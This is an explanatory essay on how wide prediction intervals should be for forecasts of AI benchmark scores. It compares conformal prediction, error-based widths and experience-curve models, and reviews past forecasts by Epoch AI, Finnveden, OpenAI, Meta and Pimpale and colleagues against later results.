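Conformal prediction appeals to forecasters because its guarantee does not depend on choosing the right curve. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits any curve to some of the models and measures its absolute errors on n others. For 95% coverage, the half-width of the interval is the error with rank

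0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up

when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. If the new model's error is equally likely to take any place in that order, the interval contains the new score at least 95% of the time, even when the curve is bad.

A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. With only six, its half-width would have to be the seventh-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. Six errors can support at most 86% coverage (six out of seven). In the example, the largest error when leaving out one model at a time is 2.3 points. Using these errors as a rough stand-in for errors on six separate test models would give an interval of 87.0 ± 2.3.

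A larger data set would fix the shortage of errors but not the extrapolation. The guarantee requires the old models and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A frontier forecast breaks this condition because the forecaster chose the target for having more compute than every other model. If the S-curve with the 80% ceiling is true, the line misses by a point or two between 23.0 and 25.5 but by 9.4 points at 26.5. The forecaster could not detect that larger miss from errors in the lower range, however many there were.

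Some versions of the method give more weight to old models that resemble the new one. They need at least some models in the target's range of compute, and there are none at ten times the compute of the largest training run.

### Widths from past errors

Forecasters in other fields have long faced these problems. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) explains that the usual intervals are too narrow because forecasters use the data to choose a model and then calculate the interval as if that model were true. The environment can also change after the model is fitted. As a result, errors on new data are typically larger than residuals. He considers uncertainty in the estimated parameters a lesser problem in large samples, but says it can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially in models with many parameters. In an earlier paper, *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993),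 he considers careful model specification most important.

Chatfield also points out that a prediction interval's stated probability applies to a single future value, not to several at once. If a forecaster publishes 95% intervals for ten benchmarks and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one score falls outside its interval is 40%. Benchmark errors tend to be positively correlated, which lowers this chance but makes several misses at once more likely.

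Prediction intervals can be much too narrow even in routine forecasting. Nominal 95% intervals from a common family of time-series models may cover only 71% to 87% of later values, according to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*.

One remedy is to base the width on actual forecast errors. Gardner calculated the variance of the errors separately for each distance ahead, then applied Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. For 95% coverage, it gives an interval of 4.5 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. On 111 data series, his intervals contained 95.8% of later observations. Chebyshev's inequality usually produces much higher coverage than that, so the wide multiplier was probably compensating for fitted variances that were too small.

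The closest parallel to a compute–score curve is the experience curve, which relates a product's cost to the total number of units made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) back-tested the experience curve on 51 products and technologies, fitting it each time to only a few data points, usually five yearly changes.

Their statistical model differs from ordinary regression in an important way. In a regression, each observation scatters around a fixed line, so a high score this time says nothing about the next one. Lafond and colleagues assumed that deviations accumulate, so that a technology which gets ahead of its trend stays ahead. When experience grows by the same factor at every step, the expected squared error τ steps ahead is

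σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ² is the variance of the steps around their average and m is the number of past steps. The first term is the new noise that builds up on the way, and the second is the error in the estimated trend.

The six invented models can be treated the same way. Their five steps are gains of 8, 6, 11, 7 and 9 points, with an average of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 1.92. The target at 26.5 is two steps beyond the last model, so the forecast is 71 + 2 × 8.2 = 87.4%. Its standard error is

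1.92 × √(2 + 4/5) = 3.2 points

and the 95% prediction interval is 87.4 ± 8.9, or 78.5% to 96.3%. This interval is almost twice as wide as the regression's, although the forecast has hardly changed. Which one suits AI models better depends on how long advantages last. A developer's good training data usually carry over to its next model, which favours accumulating deviations, while a format problem or an unlucky test run doesn't.

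Lafond and colleagues observed larger errors than the basic formula predicted, so they changed the noise model to allow correlation between successive steps. This made the theoretical errors agree with the observed ones. They could do this because they had errors from many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had already found that, after suitable scaling, errors from different technologies and forecast horizons follow roughly the same distribution. Forecasters can therefore use past errors for other technologies to estimate how wide the prediction interval for a new one should be.

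AI forecasters could pool errors across benchmarks in the same way, dividing each error by the one its own formula predicts. The pool would contain less information than the number of errors suggests, because most of them would come from the same few frontier models. With only one benchmark, the six-model example allows just two back-tests that fit at least three models and forecast a full order of magnitude ahead. Fitting the first three models and forecasting the one at 25.0 gives an error of 3.7 points, and fitting the first four and forecasting the one at 25.5 gives an error of 0.9. Applying Chebyshev's multiplier to those two errors would give an interval of about ± 12 points, and its width would depend almost entirely on the larger error.

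## How past forecasts and their intervals have fared

Few public forecasts of benchmark scores are old enough to check, and most of those gave a single number without an interval. Their errors still show how wide an interval would have needed to be to include the actual score.

### Back-tests on aggregate scores

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) contains the broadest back-test, covering 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. It used MMLU, a set of exam questions, and BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 tasks on which the best reported model had scored no higher than the average human rater (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023).

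Epoch AI plotted benchmark scores against scaled compute, the least training compute that could reach a model's loss. It estimated that loss from the model's size and training data. It used scaled compute instead of raw training compute because developers often train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on more data than is efficient, and this takes more compute than the resulting loss requires. Epoch AI then fitted a sigmoid to the models with less scaled compute and measured the curve's error on those with more.

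Forecasts of aggregate benchmark scores had a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points when they extrapolated one order of magnitude in training compute, and the error grew gradually with longer extrapolations. Curves fitted only to low-scoring models could not predict far ahead, because scores rose steeply at higher compute.

If the errors were normally distributed, a mean absolute error of 6 points would mean a standard deviation of about 7.5 points and a 95% prediction interval of about ± 15 points. In the six-model example, the regression formula gave an interval of ± 4.8 points at the same distance. With errors as large as those in the back-test, that interval would contain the new score only about half the time.

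Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty with multiple choice to the probability that models give to wrong options. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still get the question wrong if a wrong option's probability is higher. Epoch AI's fits for single tasks still predicted scores better than random guessing or using each task's average score.

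### The forecast of 80% on BIG-Bench

Epoch AI also forecast that, if trends continued, larger models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, roughly human level, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers have since published scores mainly for BIG-Bench Hard, the subset in Epoch AI's plot. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports scores of 81.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 85.9% for the 405-billion-parameter version. Training Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by a count of operations, and its scaled compute can't be higher. It therefore passed 80% with about a tenth of the compute in the central forecast. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models scored above 90% by February 2025.

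The statement made with 90% confidence was right, since a model scored above 80% with well under 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. But it set only an upper limit. If the uncertainty was symmetric on the log axis, the matching 80% interval would start at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the training compute of Llama 3 70B.

Some of this early success may come from test questions in the training data. Meta classed 95% of BIG-Bench Hard as contaminated and estimated that this raised the 70B model's score by 36 points and the 405B model's by 41. These estimates are rough because they depend on the 5% of questions that were clean, and because Meta chose the contamination cutoff that gave the largest significant effect. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out BIG-Bench results because parts of the benchmark had got into the training data, so GPT-4 can't serve as an earlier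 check.

How evaluators run the test matters as much. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) lists scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the chat version of Llama 3 70B got 65% on BIG-Bench Hard, 17 points less than Meta reported for the base model. None of the 51 listed models reached 80%, and Qwen2.5-72B, trained with about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 73%. A forecast of 80% near 6 × 10^25 FLOP still looked reasonable on the leaderboard's version of the test, but on Meta's version it overestimated the compute needed by a factor of ten.

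### Extrapolations from GPT-3

An older public forecast, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020), used even fewer models, eight sizes of GPT-3 all trained on 300 billion tokens. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 the estimated maximum. He then plotted the scores against loss and extended the trends with straight lines and sigmoids. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the sigmoids to be more likely too low than too high, but gave no formal interval.

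*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* added Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM to the extrapolation in April 2022, and Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in May 2023. Only four of the original benchmarks had comparable GPT-4 scores. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC, a science test, about as expected on HellaSwag, and below the curve on Winogrande and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times GPT-3's compute, and on average its scores were on the trend.

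This was a decent result for a simple method, but a weak test of the 2020 curves. By 2023 Finnveden had refitted them with PaLM's scores and switched to the Chinchilla scaling law, which raised the predicted rate of progress even without data from new models. GPT-4's compute was an outside estimate. GPT-4 also scored 96% on ARC and 95% on HellaSwag, so close to the maximum that it had little room to score above the curves. Better training methods should have put GPT-4 above a correct curve for older models, so the fact that its average fell on the trend could mean that two errors cancelled.

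### Developers' forecasts of their own models

Developers have an easier task, because they know the compute and can keep the recipe fixed. OpenAI registered its GPT-4 forecasts for HumanEval, the programming test, before training ended. It fitted them to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Instead of the usual score, it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem):

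−average of ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems, because small models solve them too rarely to measure, and sorted the rest by difficulty into six groups, about 25 problems per group. It published a plot for the third-easiest group, where its forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below its forecast. OpenAI says the fit used "several smaller models" and gives no prediction interval.

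A forecast of the average log pass rate can be accurate and still leave the benchmark score uncertain, because different scores can have the same average log. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average log pass rate as two problems with 30% each, but the first pair's average pass rate is 50% and the second pair's is 30%. The GPT-4 forecast also left out the hardest HumanEval problems, which counted towards the model's published score of 67%.

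Meta's forecast for Llama 3 405B was closer to an ordinary benchmark forecast. Meta trained models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, selected the most efficient model size at each compute budget, and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on correct answers in ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC. It then converted this loss into accuracy with a sigmoid fitted partly to the older Llama 2 models. Llama 3 405B used 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute than the largest new model in the fit.

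Meta's forecast for its 405B model was slightly too low. The model scored 96.1%. Meta did not publish the size of the error or a prediction interval. The ± 1.1 points beside the score cover only the uncertainty from sampling questions.

A small miss is also easier so close to the maximum score, where an error of 0.5 in log-odds lowers the score by only 2.4 points. Meta's result is good evidence that the two-step method did not fail badly over a very long extrapolation. It is weaker evidence of how the method would do on a harder test, where the same model might score 50%.

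### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale and colleagues, several of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared six ways to forecast the best models' benchmark scores. Each method started from either scaled compute or release date, and predicted the score either directly or through one of two measures of general ability. These measures were the first principal component of the benchmark scores and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

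They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
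| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The differences between methods are uncertain because few of the 38 models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. Some of the data were also poor. The leaderboard listed Qwen2.5-72B at 1% on MATH Level 5, while Epoch AI measured 58%. Pimpale and colleagues used all models to fit the step from general ability to benchmark score, so such values could distort their curves.

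The forecasts predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because developers of most frontier models no longer publish training compute. They therefore test extrapolation with few data points, but not the curve relating compute to scores. They covered SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research), where a score of 1 matches human experts. One version assumed a simple agent program around the model, and another assumed the best public agents.

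Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agents | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

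The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. It was much too low on RE-Bench, although the final score there covers only five of the seven tasks. The RE-Bench curve was fitted to eight models with scores between 0.15 and 0.51, using an assumed ceiling of 1.67. The survey did better on RE-Bench and slightly worse on the other two benchmarks.

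The simple-agent forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by more. Willison reports a February 2026 comparison in which every model ran in the same basic program, with access only to a command line. Claude Opus 4.5, released before the end of 2025, solved 76.8% of the problems, 23 percentage points more than forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to give 95% intervals for dates rather than scores. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, which is within the interval and close to the central date. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the central estimate was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score by the end of 2025, at least on the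 five tasks. This is also within the interval, but an interval of almost eight years was likely to contain the date.

They expected models using a simple agent to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified only in January 2028. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026 with Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple agent. This score also shows how uncertain estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are. Epoch AI had cited estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty, which suggest a ceiling of 90% to 95%, below the score Claude Opus 5 reached. Either the estimates were too high or models can pass some faulty questions, perhaps because they saw the solutions in training.

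### Curves, training methods and tools

A forecast can be wrong because the curve was wrong, developers changed how they train models, or testers changed how they run the benchmark. A prediction interval for the published score has to account for all three, even though only the first is a failure of curve fitting.

A forecaster needs models with the same training recipe and test procedure to isolate the curve's error. Krajewski and colleagues had both, and their forecasts missed by about two points on average. Epoch AI's error was larger, at 6 points, partly because of differences between developers and partly because it extrapolated further.

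Models with similar compute can score very differently depending on how they were trained. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder replacement for BIG-Bench Hard, Kazemi and colleagues found that the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best model trained for reasoning 44.8%, using an average that heavily penalises weak tasks. Compute may account for some of the gap, but pretraining compute alone would predict it poorly. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models could make their forecasts too low. The forecasts did turn out too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified.

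The effect of tools is the easiest to measure, because testers can run the same model with different tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple program that Pimpale and colleagues wrote and 62% with the best public one. This 29-point difference is larger than most forecast errors in this field. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent program, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). It retested key models and now plots only the new results by default. A forecaster who mixed old and new scores would have counted the effect of the upgrade as progress in the models.

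The 23-point miss for simple agents is harder to split into separate causes. The command-line program in the 2026 comparison differed from the one used for the forecast, which also had a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer program would show how much of the miss came from the tools. The rest would combine the curve's error with the effect of reasoning training, which almost none of the models used to fit the forecast had.

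### How to score an interval

The most direct check on a set of intervals is coverage, the share of results that fall inside them, but wider intervals score better on it. A forecaster who always gives 0% to 100% has perfect coverage but provides no information. Judging intervals by width alone favors the narrowest ones, even when they miss the result.

The interval score combines the two. It goes back to a 1972 paper by the statistician Robert Winkler, which *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, also cites. For an interval from l to u with a stated coverage of 1 − α and an outcome y, the score is

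(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each point of distance outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 points of width.

With that penalty, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the range that truly has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the width and saves 40 whenever the outcome is above it. The expected saving equals the added width when the chance of an outcome above the upper end is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end.

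The next table scores the intervals from the six-model example for three possible results at 26.5.

| 95% interval | Score if result is 78% | Score if result is 84% | Score if result is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear fit, 82.3 to 91.8 | 181.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Logit fit, 79.6 to 85.2 | 69.6 | 5.6 | 197.6 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100, 78.3 to 95.3 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| S-curve, ceiling 80, 75.6 to 78.8 | 3.2 | 211.2 | 451.2 |
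| Equal mixture, 76.5 to 93.3 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

The mixture never has the best score, but it avoids the large penalties. After a single result, one of the narrow intervals would look best, mostly by luck, so it takes many results to identify a good method.

### Why the record is thin

Suppose someone published 95% prediction intervals for 11 independent benchmark results, and all 11 results fell inside. A method with a true coverage of 72% would still achieve this almost 3% of the time, so a 95% confidence interval for the coverage has a lower limit of about 72%. Raising that limit to 90% would require 36 independent results, all inside their intervals. A method with 80% coverage would get at least 10 of 11 results inside about a third of the time, and few readers would then notice that its intervals were too narrow.

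Real records provide weaker evidence than this, because back-tests share data. The six-model example allows two back-tests that forecast a full order of magnitude ahead, on the models at 25.0 and 25.5. Even if all the models scatter independently around a true straight line, the two errors have a correlation of 0.43, because the three smallest models appear in both fits. The two tests together provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If both fits predict the model at 25.5, the correlation rises to 0.63.

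The back-test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* fits the curve to models below a compute limit, raises that limit step by step, and predicts the same most expensive model each time. The errors fall and then level off as the limit rises, which helps show how far ahead the method works. But because the target is always the same model, an unusual one would affect every result.

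Errors from different forecasters are also not independent. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The forecasts for the end of 2025 from the survey and from Pimpale and colleagues were also too high. All three drew on the same few models and the same rapid rise in scores, so their errors provide little more evidence than one error would.

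The most accurate forecasting method on one benchmark can be the least accurate on another. When *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* back-tested three methods on OLMo-3-7B, its own method had the smallest error on ARC Challenge, at 2.2 points, and the largest on ARC Easy, at 4.9.

Selective publication probably makes past forecasts look more accurate than they were. Meta showed one benchmark and OpenAI plotted one of its six groups, and neither had to publish a forecast that failed. More importantly, few forecasts came with an interval that could be checked against the result. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* notes that earlier methods gave only point predictions. Its own intervals did well, but only for models within the range of sizes in the data.

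### Useful forecasts with intervals that are too narrow

Epoch AI concluded from its back-tests that extrapolating from compute is a promising way to forecast AI capabilities. That seems fair for aggregate scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead, where the average error was 6 points. This is small compared with the gap between chance and human-level scores, and a developer could use such a forecast to judge whether the next model will score nearer 50% or 80%.

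The stated intervals have a worse record. The MaMMUT image model scored below its 95% confidence interval, and in the tests by Zhang and colleagues the share of models above the boundary was sometimes more than double the intended 2%. The date intervals from Pimpale and colleagues held, but they were wide, and only two of them have clear outcomes. These cases involve different kinds of interval, so they can't be combined into a coverage rate, but they fit the pattern of narrow intervals that Chatfield described in other fields.

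Basing the interval width on past forecast errors changes the advice to the developer who promised extra security if a model scores above 85%. Epoch AI's back-test gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With that width, the chance of passing the threshold falls from 85% to about 60% under the linear fit and rises from 3% to about 37% under the logit fit. The choice of curve then matters much less, and a developer who considers being caught unprepared ten times as bad as acting early should install the measures under either curve.

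Grok 4 beat the rough forecast for GPQA Diamond by 23 points, so even an interval of ± 15 points would have been too narrow. Epoch AI's back-test used models from before reasoning training became common, so its errors could not reflect that change.
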